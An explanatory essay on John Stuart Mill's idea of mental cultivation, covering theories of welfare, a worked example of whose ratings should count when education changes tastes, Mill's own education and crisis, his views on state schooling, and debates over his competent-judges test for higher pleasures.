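# Mental cultivation as a part of welfare that changes how welfare is judged

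## Why a cultivated taste is hard to count as a gain

Mental cultivation is the development of a person's knowledge, feeling and imagination so that more things interest them. The phrase covers both the process, such as schooling, and the result, as in an adult who reads history for pleasure or stops to look at an old church. It comes from the English philosopher John Stuart Mill's *Utilitarianism* (1863), which defends the view that actions are right in so far as they promote happiness. Most people would agree that a cultivated mind is good to have, but it is hard to count how much good it does, because cultivation changes the person who is counting. Someone who learns to enjoy poetry will rate poems differently from before, and probably the lessons too.

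Mill raised cultivation while answering critics who thought happiness was beyond human reach. He used "happiness" to mean a life with moments of rapture, few and brief pains, and many different pleasures, led by someone who does not expect more from life than it can give. He conceded that constant rapture is impossible. He thought a satisfied life consists mainly of tranquillity and excitement, though many people are satisfied with only one. Tranquil people can be content with very little pleasure, and people with plenty of excitement can tolerate a good deal of pain. 1000-Word Philosophy's *John Stuart Mill on The Good Life* (2020) interprets him as suggesting that the best lives combine the two. He did think they were natural allies, since a long spell of either makes people want the other.

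Mill thought that when people in tolerable circumstances find too little in life to enjoy, the main cause is that they care for nobody but themselves. Without private affections or public concerns, they have less to be excited about, and what they have loses its value as death approaches. People who leave loved ones behind, by contrast, can be as interested in life at the end as they were in youth. Mill ranked "want of mental cultivation" as the second cause, after selfishness.

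Mill called a mind cultivated if it had access to knowledge and had learned, to a tolerable degree, to use its faculties. It did not have to be a philosopher's mind. Such a mind, he wrote, finds "sources of inexhaustible interest in all that surrounds it", including nature, art, poetry, history, and the ways and prospects of mankind. He admitted that people can grow indifferent to all this, but only if they never had a moral or human interest in it and were merely satisfying curiosity. He thought this level of cultivation modest enough that everyone born in a civilized country could inherit it, and he blamed bad education and bad social arrangements for the fact that most people did not.

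Cultivation differs from the rest of this list because it is meant to change a person's standards of judgement, which are the tastes, the values and the level counted as satisfactory that they use to rate experiences and lives. A quieter house or a more exciting job improves a life by standards the person already has, at least roughly. Affection may change those standards, as many new parents could report. Whether the change made by cultivation counts as a gain depends partly on what welfare is.

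### Three theories of welfare

Philosophers usually sort accounts of welfare, or well-being, into three families. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* describes each family and the standard objections to it.

Hedonists hold that welfare is the balance of pleasure over pain. Jeremy Bentham, the founder of English utilitarianism, measured a pleasure mainly by how long it lasts and how intense it is. One objection is that, on this measure, the life of an oyster that feels a faint pleasure would be better than eighty years of a fulfilling human life if it lasted long enough, which many people refuse to believe. Another is Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give its users any experiences they liked, such as the experience of writing a great novel, while they wrote nothing. For a hedonist, cultivation is worth exactly the extra pleasure it brings, so a pill that brought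 the same pleasure would be worth just as much.

On the preference-satisfaction view, which philosophers also call the desire theory, a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want. Economists adopted this view because pleasure is hard to measure and choices are visible. A preference counts as satisfied when the world matches it, whether or not the person feels anything. *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)* points out the awkward consequence that a preference can be satisfied either by changing the world to fit it or by changing the preference to fit the world. Derek Parfit's case of addiction shows the problem. A drug gives no pleasure, but it creates a strong desire for itself every morning, and the supply is free and endless. If welfare is the total of satisfied desires, each morning's dose adds to it. Giving priority to desires about one's life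 as a whole avoids this result, since most people prefer not to be addicts, but it works badly for a young man who has lived in a monastery since early childhood. Offered work outside as a cook or a gardener, he chooses to stay, with no conception of either job. He might well have been better off as a gardener. Someone who has never learned to read a poem is in a similar position.

Objective list theorists hold that several things, such as knowledge or friendship, are good for people for reasons other than the pleasure they bring or the desires they satisfy. Cultivation fits easily on such a list. The usual complaint is that the list is elitist, because it credits people with benefits they neither enjoy nor want. Some philosophers reply with a hybrid theory, on which the items on the list benefit people only when people also enjoy or want them. That version suits cultivation rather well,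 because lessons bring a reader to enjoy or want poems that were already available, and the poems then benefit the reader. But somebody still has to decide what goes on the list, and according to the encyclopedia, the only guide is reflective judgement.

Mill's account of welfare is hard to classify. He defined happiness as pleasure and the absence of pain, which sounds like plain hedonism. He also wrote that the ingredients of happiness are various and each desirable in itself, which sounds like a plural account, on which several different things make a life go well. Two articles in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy disagree about this. *John Stuart Mill* finds little reason to doubt his hedonism, while *Mill's Moral and Political Philosophy* finds his ranking of some pleasures above others hard to reconcile with hedonism on any reading.

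### From a theory to an objective

To act on a theory of welfare, a government or the builder of a machine also needs an objective, which is the quantity they set a policy or a machine to increase.

In Britain, for example, HM Treasury's *Wellbeing Guidance for Appraisal* (2021) tells officials how to use people's ratings of their own wellbeing when weighing up policies, alongside older methods of cost-benefit analysis. The ratings come from surveys in which the Office for National Statistics asks, among other things, how satisfied people are with their lives, on a scale from 0 to 10. According to What Works Wellbeing's *Wellbeing in policy* (2020), every point on the scale counts as equally valuable, and an analyst estimates a lifetime's welfare by adding up the yearly ratings, with some discount for future years. A WELLBY is one point for one person for one year, and the Centre for Economic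 Performance at the London School of Economics gives its current official value as £15,920 in 2024 prices.

The Treasury's guidance lists education among the things that affect well-being, partly through what it enables people to do. That is surely right, since a qualification leads to a better job, and the better job to a higher well-being rating. Education can also change the standards people use to rate their well-being, and there is no obvious way to count that separate effect by simple addition.

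### Ten years of entertainment or nine of poetry

Suppose a woman has ten years of leisure. She can spend all ten on light entertainment, or she can take lessons in the first year and read poetry for the other nine. As she is now, she rates a year of entertainment at 5, a year of lessons at −2 and a year of poetry at 1. If she takes the lessons, her tastes change, and from the second year on she rates entertainment at 3, lessons at 4 and poetry at 8. Either the earlier self, the woman before this change, or the later self, the woman after it, could judge the same ten years.

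| Whose ratings | Ten years of entertainment | One year of lessons, nine of poetry | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The earlier self's throughout | 10 × 5 = 50 | −2 + (9 × 1) = 7 | Entertainment ahead by 43 |
| The later self's throughout | 10 × 3 = 30 | 4 + (9 × 8) = 76 | Lessons ahead by 46 |
| Those of the self living in each year | 10 × 5 = 50 | −2 + (9 × 8) = 70 | Lessons ahead by 20 |

The earlier self is not mistaken in rating a year of poetry at 1, because with the ear she has, that is what it would be worth to her. A fuller description of the poems would not change her rating. She could learn that her later self will give poetry an 8 and might take that as a reason to enrol, but she would then be deferring to another judge's rating rather than correcting her own.

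She will approve of whichever course she takes, so asking her afterwards can't show whether she chose well. If she stays with entertainment, she keeps the standards by which it scores 50 and lessons score 7, but if she takes the lessons, she acquires standards by which they score 76 and entertainment scores 30.

The bottom row of the table seems like a fair solution because each self rates only the years she lives through. A yearly survey would collect roughly the same ratings. Carroll, Foote and colleagues define this sum for AI systems as "real-time reward", and the sum in the top row as "initial reward", in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024). The points cannot quite be points of life satisfaction, since the official scale has no negative numbers. If they were, the gap of 20 would be worth £318,400 before discounting, but on the earlier self's ratings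 the same lessons would be a loss of £684,560.

But the bottom row adds the earlier self's −2 to the later self's 8s, which assumes that both women marked on the same scale. Economists have long argued over whether such comparisons mean anything. The result is fairly sensitive to this assumption, since entertainment would come out ahead again if a point from the later self counted for less than about 0.72 of a point from the earlier self.

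Her rating of entertainment also falls, from 5 to 3. Mill expected something like this when he wrote that a being of higher faculties "requires more to make him happy". The lessons caused this loss, yet on the later self's ratings it counts in their favour, because it lowers the value of the alternative. This alone accounts for 20 of the 46 points in her margin. In an extreme case, the lessons could spoil her pleasures, leaving her rating entertainment at 0, the lessons themselves at 0 and poetry at only 2. Her later self would still be glad to have taken them, preferring them by 18 points to 0. But if each year is judged as she lives it, the lessons bring her 16 points, where entertainment would have brought 50.

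Counting year by year includes the loss from spoiled pleasures, but it does not distinguish cultivation from conditioning. Instead of taking lessons, she could undergo a year of unpleasant conditioning, also rated at −2, and then spend nine years watching the same light entertainment as before, now rated at 8. The total would again be 70, the same as with the lessons and nine years of poetry, although she would have learned nothing and gained no new interests.

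### Three questions in one sum

Whether the woman is better off depends on the theory of welfare. A hedonist who trusts the ratings as reports of pleasure will add them up year by year and conclude that she is better off by 20 points, whether she had the poetry lessons or the conditioning. A preference theorist cannot answer without first settling which of her preferences count. An objective list theorist will ask how she spends the nine years, and could think poetry good for her even if she had kept rating it at 1. On the hybrid theory, poetry makes her better off only if it is worth having and she enjoys it.

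Her earlier self has a claim to judge whether she is better off, because she makes the decision and sits through the dull year. Her later self knows both ways of living, and Mill gave the verdict to people who know both, but the lessons that qualify her to judge also gave her the taste she judges by. A teacher or parent might know better than either. Even a correct verdict would not entitle anyone to act on it, because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a theory of well-being has no direct moral implications. A person can hold a thoroughly elitist view of what is good for people and still oppose any interference with how they live, and on some interpretations Mill came close to doing so.

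The remaining question is what quantity a provider should be told to increase. A provider is whoever brings the cultivation about, such as a parent, a school, a state, an online platform or an AI system. The answers to the other two questions do not settle this one by themselves, because a provider with a target may find a cheaper way to reach it than the one its designers intended. A school that had to maximize the earlier self's total would never offer this woman the poetry class. If it had to maximize the yearly ratings, it would offer the class unless the conditioning cost less.

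## What Mill thought cultivation does, and who may provide it, 1826–1859

Mill's father James, a historian and an ally of Bentham, educated him at home and tried to make him take pleasure in whatever benefited mankind. In his *Autobiography*, published in 1873, Mill wrote that this education had put him twenty-five years ahead of his contemporaries but had also left him, at twenty, unable to enjoy anything.

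### A single teacher

Mill started Greek at about three, from word cards that his father wrote out for him, and Latin in his eighth year. He prepared his Greek at the table where James Mill was writing a history of India. He had no Greek-English dictionary, so he interrupted his father to ask about every word he did not know. On walks before breakfast, he told his father what he had read the day before. His father talked to him about civilization, government, morality and "mental cultivation", and made him restate what he said in his own words. Mill began logic at about twelve and political economy at thirteen. He denied that this was cramming, because his father never told him anything he might work out for himself until he had tried and failed.

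Mill learned Greek from his father and also adopted his standards of judgement. He sided with England in the American War until his father corrected him. He read William Mitford's history of Greece over and over, but always sympathised with the side Mitford opposed, because his father had warned him about Mitford's Tory prejudices. James Mill also kept his son from hearing praise, and compared him with what a man could and ought to do instead of with other boys. As a result, the boy thought himself rather backward, although he was one of the best-read children in England.

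The teaching was based on a psychological theory called associationism. James Mill believed that circumstances form a person's whole character by linking ideas together, and that education could therefore improve people without limit. According to the theory, when two ideas occur together often enough, either one will call up the other. If a mother praises her son every time he shares his food, he gradually associates the pleasure of praise with sharing, until he enjoys sharing even when nobody is there to praise him. Blame attaches pain in the same way. All likes and dislikes come from such associations, apart from those that come from bodily pleasures. The educator's job is to attach pleasure to things that benefit everyone, and pain to things that do harm. If this is right, the poetry lessons and the year of conditioning in the example of the ten years' leisure worked by the same mechanism,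 and differed only in what they attached pleasure to.

Bentham would have compared the two by the amount of pleasure they produced. *Poetry, Pushpin and the Non-Instrumental Valuing of Nature*, an article on Mill's debt to Wordsworth, sums up his position in the slogan "pushpin is as good as poetry" (pushpin was a children's game). On this view, pleasures do not differ in quality, and no object is more fitting to enjoy than another, except that enjoying it may lead to more pleasure later. The article attributes the same position to James Mill, but his son remembered him as always ranking intellectual enjoyments above the rest, even when judged only as pleasures.

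### The crisis of 1826

In the autumn of 1826, Mill was in what he called "a dull state of nerves" when he asked himself whether he would be happy if every reform he was working for came about at once, and realized that he would not. For months afterwards he read his favourite books without feeling anything. He kept working out of habit and even made speeches at his debating society, but could later remember almost nothing of that year's debates.

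Mill blamed the way his father had taught him to take pleasure in the public good. His father had used praise and blame to create this association, which had no natural basis. Analysis, the skill his father had trained hardest, takes ideas apart to see which really belong together. Someone who studies fire will associate it with burns more firmly than ever, because fire does cause burns. But if he asks why he takes pleasure in the improvement of mankind, and finds only that people used to praise him for it, the pleasure is likely to fade. Mill concluded that analysis makes people prudent but is "a perpetual worm at the root both of the passions and of the virtues". He still believed that caring about others was the surest way to be happy, but this belief did not make him care.

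Mill began to recover about half a year later, while reading the memoirs of the French writer Jean-François Marmontel. In one scene, the young Marmontel, whose father has just died, promises to be everything to his family. Mill cried, and was relieved to find that he could. Ordinary pleasures came back, with relapses. In the autumn of 1828 he picked up Wordsworth's shorter poems out of curiosity. He had tried Byron at his lowest point, but Byron seemed as worn out as he was. Wordsworth wrote about mountains, which Mill had loved since a trip to the Pyrenees, although he thought a second-rate landscape would have shown him mountains just as well. The poems helped him because they expressed "states of feeling, and of thought coloured by feeling", and by reading them he learned to have such feelings himself.

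Wordsworth's poems also relieved Mill's fear that people would stop enjoying life once reformers had removed the hardships they struggled against. He had even worried that composers would run out of tunes. In the poems he found a pleasure that needed no struggle and that everybody could share, and he could analyse as much as he liked without losing it.

It is not obvious why this pleasure survived analysis when his zeal for reform had not. Mill came closest to an explanation in an argument with his friend John Roebuck, who thought that cultivating feelings through the imagination meant cultivating illusions. Mill answered that he could feel the beauty of a cloud at sunset while knowing that it was water vapour, and could act on that knowledge whenever he needed to. This is a good reply to Roebuck because it shows that the feeling does not depend on a mistake, but it does not explain why only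 one of the feelings survived, since his zeal for reform did not depend on a mistake either. If associationism is true, he also acquired both feelings in much the same way, his love of mountains from the Pyrenees and his love of mankind from his father. According to *Poetry, Pushpin and the Non-Instrumental Valuing of Nature*, a person who responds to nature as Wordsworth did takes the significance of the landscape seriously, rather than treating the landscape as one of many possible triggers for a pleasant sensation. If that was Mill's experience, he had moved further from Bentham than he admitted, because he still held that happiness was the only end of life.

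Mill's story in the *Autobiography* is better evidence of what he came to believe than of how minds work, because it is a single case that he wrote up himself long afterwards. Alexander Brady, introducing *The Collected Works of John Stuart Mill, Volume XVIII* (1977), mentions a Freudian explanation of the crisis by A. W. Levi and a simpler one, overwork. Mill had recently edited five volumes of Bentham's manuscripts while holding down an office job, writing for newspapers and teaching his brothers and sisters. By his own dates, Mill had been getting better for well over a year before he opened Wordsworth's poems, which counts against giving them too much credit.

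Mill came to believe that people find happiness by aiming at something else, such as an art or the good of others. He wrote, "Ask yourself whether you are happy, and you cease to be so." This poses a difficulty for governments that measure well-being by asking people about it. He also decided that education had to cultivate the "passive susceptibilities", his term for the capacity to be moved, as well as the capacity to reason and act. He thought knowledge and logic did harm when nothing balanced them.

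James Mill could hardly have supplied the missing part, because he despised strong emotion and saw almost no merit in the poetry of his own century. His son knew this and thought him the last person to ask for help. A pupil with only one teacher is likely to pick up the teacher's blind spots, and will find them hard to notice because the same teacher taught him what is worth noticing.

### Why the market will not supply it

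For a while Mill was attracted to rule by the wise. In 1831 he wrote to John Sterling, a friend from the debating society, about the Tory ideal of submitting to a higher intelligence and virtue. In the letter, which Brady quotes, he complained that liberals, who would leave every man to be his own guide, could hardly have shown "a more thorough ignorance of man's nature". Mill later recalled that he might easily have fallen into "over-government". By the time he published *The Principles of Political Economy* in 1848, he still had a low opinion of people's ability to choose their own cultivation, but he was much more careful about what anyone else might do about it.

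Mill started from a presumption against government action, because people usually understand their own business better than officials do and care more about it, and because they learn by managing it. Few things seemed to him more dangerous than a highly intelligent governing class in charge of a people whose own intelligence had withered. He compared this to a shepherd governing his sheep. But he objected much less to a government offering a service than to it issuing commands. A government that forbids anyone to teach without a licence restricts people's freedom, whereas one that opens a school alongside existing ones leaves them as free as before, apart from the taxes that pay for it.

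Mill then asked whether buyers can judge what they buy. They can judge most material goods, because these serve a want or a taste, and nobody else can overrule the person who has it. Things that improve people's characters are an exception. A market supplies what buyers ask for, so it serves them well only if they ask for what they need and can recognize it. But "the uncultivated cannot be competent judges of cultivation". Those who need it most usually want it least, and if they did want it, they would not know how to find it. So either nobody supplies it, or sellers supply whatever their customers mistake for it. Mill thought that a well-meaning and tolerably civilized government may fairly suppose that it is more cultivated than the average citizen. It therefore can, and in principle may, offer better instruction than most people would ask for.

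This problem is stranger than ordinary ignorance about a product. A patient who knows nothing about medicines still wants to be well, and he can usually tell afterwards whether he is. Someone who has never enjoyed a poem lacks the desire for poetry as well as information about it. If she went by her present ratings, the woman with ten years of leisure would turn down the lessons even if they were free.

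Mill's argument explains well why low demand for poetry lessons does not prove them worthless, but it is weaker on why the government should offer them. Mill did not show that governments are more cultivated than the people they govern, only that a decent one might think so "without presumption". The buyer's incompetence also does not show that the seller is competent, since a charlatan with no students could use the same argument to claim that people stay away because they need his teaching.

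### Offering without compelling

Mill treated children separately, since somebody else chooses for them anyway. He thought the law could require parents to give their children an elementary education, provided that schools were free or nearly free. Unskilled workers could not pay the full cost out of their wages, and most charity schools were so bad that they hardly counted as schools, so he thought the state had a duty to pay. He did not expect this to make people dependent on the state, because real instruction strengthens the mind. He called it "help towards doing without help". By contrast, the drug in Parfit's case of addiction leaves people needing more of it.

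On the other hand, Mill thought nobody should have to use the state's own schools. He said that a government must not compel or bribe anyone to attend them, favour their former pupils, or require rival schools to seek its permission. It could require people to learn certain things, but not dictate how or from whom they learned them. For adults this leaves a gap in the argument, because if the people who most need cultivation want it least, a free class with no pressure to attend will mostly attract people who need it less. Mill thought cultivated people could say as forcefully as they liked what they found admirable or contemptible, and even had a duty to do so, so persuasion might bring in some of those who would otherwise stay away. He seems to have accepted that others would still not attend.

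Mill had two reasons for forbidding a government monopoly on teaching. One was that even excellent government teachers would not know everything that all other teachers together knew. The other was that a government able to form people's opinions and sentiments from childhood "can do with them whatever it pleases".

In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill added that people develop judgement, and even moral preferences, by making choices, much as they develop muscles by using them. Someone who follows a custom merely because it is the custom gets no practice "either in discerning or in desiring what is best". He wanted people to be taught what earlier generations had found out, and then to decide as adults how much of it applied to them. So a desire can be a person's own even after a great deal of teaching, if it expresses his nature as his own culture has developed it. Sterling had once doubted that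 Mill passed this test. He and his friends had thought Mill a "made" man, who could only repeat the opinions stamped on him. Sterling changed his mind when he heard Mill defend Wordsworth, though strictly this showed only that Mill had been open to a second influence.

Later in *On Liberty*, Mill accepted that the state could enforce education and help the poor with the fees, but he objected strongly to the state directing it. He called a general state education "a mere contrivance" for making people exactly alike, in a mould that suits whoever holds power, whether a monarch, a priesthood, an aristocracy or the majority. He thought that the better such a system worked, the more complete its despotism over the mind would be. He would tolerate state schools, if they had to exist at all, only as "one among many competing experiments".

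The ban on monopoly matters more for education than for most goods, because a school with no competitors forms the people who will later judge it. A baker with no competitors can sell bad bread at a high price, but his customers will still know that it is bad. The woman in the example approves of whichever course she takes. If everyone takes the same course, everyone will approve of it, and nobody will have the standards by which it looks like a mistake. Where there are several providers, some people will have learned to like other things, and they can object. Mill's position in the two books is therefore roughly that a provider may supply what people do not yet want, but must not be the only one to form the people who will judge the result.

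### Many providers with one bias

Several providers are not much better than one if they all have the same bias. Suppose a town has five schools, each with a one-in-five chance of neglecting poetry. If the schools do so independently, the chance that all five neglect it is 0.2⁵, or about one in 3,000. If all five hire their teachers from one college and copy its faults, and the college has a one-in-five chance of neglecting poetry, the chance is one in five, the same as with a single school.

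Mill's youth was rather like the town with one college. His father stopped teaching him when he was about fourteen, and he then learned from Bentham's books, his father's friends, and a study group of a dozen or so young men who met at half past eight in the morning to argue about economics and logic. The group's members were independent enough to correct James Mill's economics, but hardly any of them thought feelings worth cultivating, and they used "sentimentality" as an insult. When Mill and his friends founded the debating society, their main difficulty was finding enough Tories to argue with. The opponents they did find were useful, because Sterling and his friend Frederick Maurice, both followers of Coleridge, took seriously much that the Benthamites had left out.

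Competition can also produce a shared bias. The charity schools that Mill thought so bad were numerous and had no monopoly. By his own argument, schools that compete for parents who cannot recognize a good education will tend to fail in similar ways. In *On Liberty* he considered businesses that profit from the tastes they encourage, such as gambling houses and sellers of strong drink. He could not decide whether the law should punish people for running gambling houses. He called the drink sellers' interest in promoting drunkenness "a real evil" and thought it justified some restrictions, though he opposed limiting the number of pubs to keep people from temptation. More sellers would not give drinkers more impartial advice, because each new seller would have the same interest.

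Sometimes a whole society shares the bias. Mill complained that his contemporaries "exercise choice only among things commonly done", and that society offered only a few moulds for character. He hoped that the few people capable of original experiments in living would show everyone else what they were missing. His rule against monopoly protects such people by letting them open a school without asking permission, but it can't ensure that anyone will think of opening one or that pupils will come. Mill took from the German writer Wilhelm von Humboldt the idea that human development requires "freedom, and a variety of situations", but a state can leave its schools entirely free without getting much variety.

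The rule also cannot distinguish cultivation from conditioning, since five clinics could compete to condition people to enjoy the same light entertainment. When providers do differ, their former pupils will disagree about which education was best, because each will judge by the standards their own education gave them. To settle that disagreement, Mill needed a way to decide whose preference should count.

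## Mill's test by experienced judges and the charge of circularity, from 1861

In the second chapter of *Utilitarianism*, which first appeared in 1861 as a series of magazine articles, Mill asked what makes one pleasure more valuable than another, apart from being greater in amount. He thought the only possible answer was to leave the decision to people who know both pleasures and can still enjoy both.

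The appeal to experienced judges is much older than Mill. Gibbs (1986), in *Higher and Lower Pleasures*, finds it in the ninth book of Plato's *Republic*, where Plato argues that the wise should decide which pleasures are best because only they have experienced every kind, and they prefer the pleasures of the mind. Aristotle's *Rhetoric*, which James Mill made his son summarize in tables at the age of eleven, defines the greater good as the one a better man would choose. To use that test, we must already know which man is better. Mill replaced the better man with the experienced one, which seems an improvement, since we can find out whether someone has read poetry without first deciding whether poetry is good.

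### The conditions on a judge

A competent judge needs experience of both pleasures. Gibbs points out that this requirement also applies to comparisons of other things. To learn which of a university's lecture halls seats the most people, one asks somebody who knows all the halls. The judge must also be "equally capable of appreciating and enjoying" both pleasures. This is more demanding, because a person can attend many concerts without hearing what other people hear in them. Mill added that the best judges habitually observe themselves, so he did not expect everyone with the right experience to report it equally well.

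Judges have to leave moral duty aside. If someone reads Milton instead of playing cards because she feels she ought to, her choice doesn't show which she enjoys more. Mill also told judges to ignore the consequences of a pleasure. Earlier utilitarians had shown that mental pleasures are safer, cheaper and longer-lasting than bodily ones, and he wanted to know whether they are also better in themselves.

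All or almost all of the judges must share a decided preference. If they disagree, the majority decides. Mill thought even questions of quantity had to be settled by a vote, since only people who have felt both of two pains can say which is sharper.

Mill then described a stronger preference, in which judges would not give up one pleasure for any quantity of the other that "their nature is capable of". Miller, in *Mill's Utopian Utilitarianism*, treats this as a separate test that only some pairs of pleasures will pass. Other readers take it as Mill's definition of a higher pleasure. Millgram, in *Liberty, the Higher Pleasures, and Mill's Missing Science of Ethnic Jokes*, compares the resulting order to a dictionary, where the second letter of a word matters only if the first letters are the same. On this reading, pushpin would matter only in a choice between two lives with the same poetry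 in them. Miller thinks it absurd that one pleasure could be infinitely better than another. He imagines the world gaining one extra experience of the loftiest pleasure but losing all physical sexual pleasure for the next billion years, and concludes that this would be far too much to give up.

The milder reading also helps answer two recent critics, Michael Hauskeller and Kristin Schaupp, who object that most people would not give up sex or chocolate for any amount of opera or reading. Saunders, in *Recent Critics of Mill's Qualitative Hedonism*, replies that Mill never claimed they would, only that if judges had such a preference, it would show a vast difference in quality. In most cases both quality and quantity count. The philosopher Edmund Gettier published one famous paper, in 1963, and nothing else of note. A hiring committee could reasonably prefer a candidate with many slightly weaker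 papers, and still prefer Gettier to someone who had written any number of undergraduate essays. Similarly, a reader who has had enough poetry for one day can choose chocolate cake without denying that poetry is the better pleasure.

In the example of the ten years' leisure, Mill's rule favours the later self's judgement. The earlier self cannot yet enjoy poetry, so her rating of 1 does not count. The later self knows both pleasures and has a decided preference for poetry, which she rates 8 against 3 for light entertainment. The woman who underwent conditioning instead has never learned to enjoy a poem, so her 8 for light entertainment is not evidence of which pleasure is better. The rule therefore distinguishes the lessons from the conditioning, which adding up the ratings year by year could not do.

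### Happiness and content

In Mill's test, judges may prefer a pleasure even when they know it brings more discontent. Mill had to allow this because he thought people with higher faculties probably suffer more acutely, and certainly in more ways, and that any happiness they find will seem imperfect to them. People with a low capacity for enjoyment have the best chance of satisfying it completely, but Mill distinguished this contentment from happiness.

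Suppose a man can enjoy at most 4 units of pleasure and gets all 4, while a woman can enjoy 12 and gets 8. He is perfectly content. She feels the lack of the other 4, but she still enjoys twice as much as he does, and Mill would add that her pleasures are better in kind. If a survey asked both to rate their satisfaction from 0 to 10, the man might answer 10 and the woman 7. An official who took these answers at face value could conclude that her education had harmed her.

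Mill wrote that it is "better to be Socrates dissatisfied than a fool satisfied", and that if the fool disagrees, it is because he knows only his own side of the question. In *A System of Logic*, which Miller quotes, he said more harshly that a life could contain more pleasure than pain and still be "puerile and insignificant", as he believed almost everyone's life was at the time.

Mill thought "a sense of dignity" was the best name for what keeps Socrates from changing places. He also considered pride and the love of liberty, power and excitement, and thought the last two played some part. He wrote that everyone has a sense of dignity in some form, and that people in whom it is strong cannot want, for more than a moment, anything that conflicts with it.

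Dignity makes the judges' verdict harder to interpret. A woman who puts down a trashy novel because she thinks it is beneath her may have been enjoying it very much. Saunders accepts that judges may prefer poetry because they consider it nobler, without thinking it gives them more pleasure. Hauskeller agrees that many people would rather be Socrates for this kind of reason, but does not think a hedonist is entitled to count it. Mill answered that dignity is an essential part of such people's happiness. That may be true, but a sense of what is beneath one is also the kind of thing children learn from their parents.

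Mill also moved from comparing two pleasures to comparing whole lives when he asked whether anyone would agree to become a pig, a fool or a dunce. Schaupp points out that an educated person who refuses may not want to lose the variety of enjoying both intellectual and bodily pleasures. Saunders concedes that Mill was careless here. Gibbs imagines the reverse offer of a year as a disembodied spirit, with intellect, memory and will, but without sensations, emotions or the physical presence of friends. He thinks even Socrates would have refused. Refusing to live without the pleasures of the mind therefore does not show that people rank them above those of the body.

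### People who give up poetry

Many people enjoy poetry when they are young and later give it up for lower pleasures. This seems to count against Mill, because they have known both kinds. Mill replied that some people give in to temptation, just as people ruin their health while knowing that health is the greater good. Others start out with "youthful enthusiasm for everything noble" and sink into indolence and selfishness, but he did not believe that they choose to. He called the capacity for nobler feelings "a very tender plant", which can die simply from lack of nourishment, and thought that most young people's work and company soon kill it. He believed that by the time they devote themselves to lower pleasures, they can no longer find or enjoy any others.

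Mill's explanation is plausible as psychology. Clark (2010), in *Love, Poetry, and the Good Life*, compares the capacity to enjoy poetry to a skill that people improve with practice and lose through neglect. People can lose a skill without deciding that it is worthless, as when someone forgets the French she learned at school.

However, excluding people who have lost the capacity for a pleasure is a dangerous rule for counting votes. Suppose that 100 people loved poetry at twenty, and that at fifty 30 of them still prefer it while 70 prefer television. Mill could say that the 70 have lost the capacity for poetry, exclude them, and report a unanimous verdict for poetry. He could do the same if only one person still preferred it. If a preference for television were the only sign of lost capacity, nothing could count against poetry. Mill needed some other way to tell whether the 70 could still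 enjoy a poem, such as reading them one and seeing whether they noticed when the reader spoiled a line. A person who noticed, enjoyed the poem and still preferred television would count as a vote against him.

A champion of television could use the same explanation and say that the 30 loyal readers have lost the capacity to enjoy television. The woman in the example enjoys light entertainment less after her lessons, so it is doubtful that she is still equally capable of enjoying both. If the lessons had spoiled light entertainment for her altogether, she would be no better a judge of it than the fool is of philosophy. Under Mill's rule, then, if cultivation spoils people's old pleasures, it also makes them worse judges.

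Mill also overlooked innocent reasons to choose the lower pleasure. A hungry man would rather eat than read a novel, and Gibbs thinks he is right, since how much people enjoy something depends on the circumstances. Gibbs adds that some decent, intelligent people like philosophy or politics but want only a little of either. It would be strange to call them weak or stunted for that alone.

### Defining "higher" by the verdict

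Critics call Mill's test circular for more than one reason. The simplest is that he defined "higher" as whatever the judges prefer. He did write that their preference was "what I mean by difference of quality in pleasures". If that is his definition, saying that competent judges prefer the higher pleasures just means that they prefer what they prefer.

According to Saunders, the early reactions of T. H. Green, F. H. Bradley, Henry Sidgwick and G. E. Moore were largely critical. In the chapter "Hedonism" of *Principia Ethica* (1903), Moore thought that the word "higher" begged the question, and suspected that Mill used it because he was uneasy about making quantity the only standard. Moore blamed the popularity of hedonism mainly on what he called the naturalistic fallacy, the mistake of confusing goodness, which he considered unique and indefinable, with something else, such as pleasure.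 Defining "higher" as "preferred by experienced judges" looks like a similar mistake, because one can always ask whether the judges are right.

Gibbs discusses a related objection by D. D. Raphael, who argued that Mill had returned to Bentham's quantitative view without noticing. Raphael reasoned that to prefer something is to desire it more, that Mill thought desiring something more is finding it more pleasant, and that "more pleasant" sounds like a quantity. Gibbs replies that value and amount can vary separately. For example, gold is more valuable than silver, although a large pile of silver may be worth more than a small piece of gold.

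Miller answers the charge of circular definition by arguing that Mill expressed himself badly. As Miller reads him, Mill held that pleasures differ in quality whatever anyone thinks of them, and that the judges' preferences provide the only evidence of this. Gibbs supports this reading by comparing the judges to voters, who cannot decide how to vote by finding out who won. If the judges' collective verdict made a pleasure better, each judge would have to know that verdict before reaching her own. Saunders and Clark also think that the verdict is evidence of value and does not create it. Saunders mentions an earlier article by Millgram that takes the opposite view.

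Miller's reading makes the definition no longer circular, but it leaves open what the preferences are evidence of. Hauskeller complains that "quality" is only a placeholder for "more valuable". Miller finds a partial answer in a note that Mill added to his father's book on psychology. The art critic John Ruskin had argued that beautiful things suggest certain ideas, including infinity, repose and purity. Mill thought that these ideas, unlike the lower pleasures, stimulate the imagination to rise above anything in experience. But Miller admits that Mill never explained why the pleasures of the intellect are better than those of the body.

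Saunders defends Mill in another way, by denying that Mill was trying to prove that poetry is better than pushpin. Mill's opponents already believed that, so he only had to show that a utilitarian could consistently agree with them. This is a fair reading of the chapter, but it does not help a government decide whether to pay for poetry lessons, because the government cannot take the value of poetry for granted.

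### Choosing the jury

Another complaint is that Mill chose his judges for having the faculties whose value is in dispute. A person needs a fairly well-developed imagination to judge the value of poetry, and people who have spent years developing one are unlikely to conclude that the effort was wasted.

In principle, the rule is fair to both sides, since judges must also be able to enjoy the lower pleasure. A scholar who can't enjoy parties isn't qualified to judge them. Biographers have doubted Mill's own sexual experience, and Saunders says that if they are right, the rule would give his opinion of sexual pleasure little weight. In practice, most judges will know one kind of pleasure better than the other. Gibbs quotes Alan Ryan, who doubted that a philosopher who is only "a half-hearted sensualist" could judge a life of debauchery, any more than a sensualist leafing through Hume could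 judge philosophy.

Gibbs thinks people can judge a way of life without having lived it, provided they know what it consists of and something of the experience of people who have. Karl Marx could see that the urban workers of nineteenth-century England were miserable without becoming one of them. Socrates had some experience of bodily pleasures, and he knew Alcibiades, who pursued them seriously. He could also compare the times when he had to attend to his body with those when he was free to philosophize. Gibbs thinks this may work in the other direction too, and mentions a former British prime minister whose greatest regret was never having had the chance to go to university.

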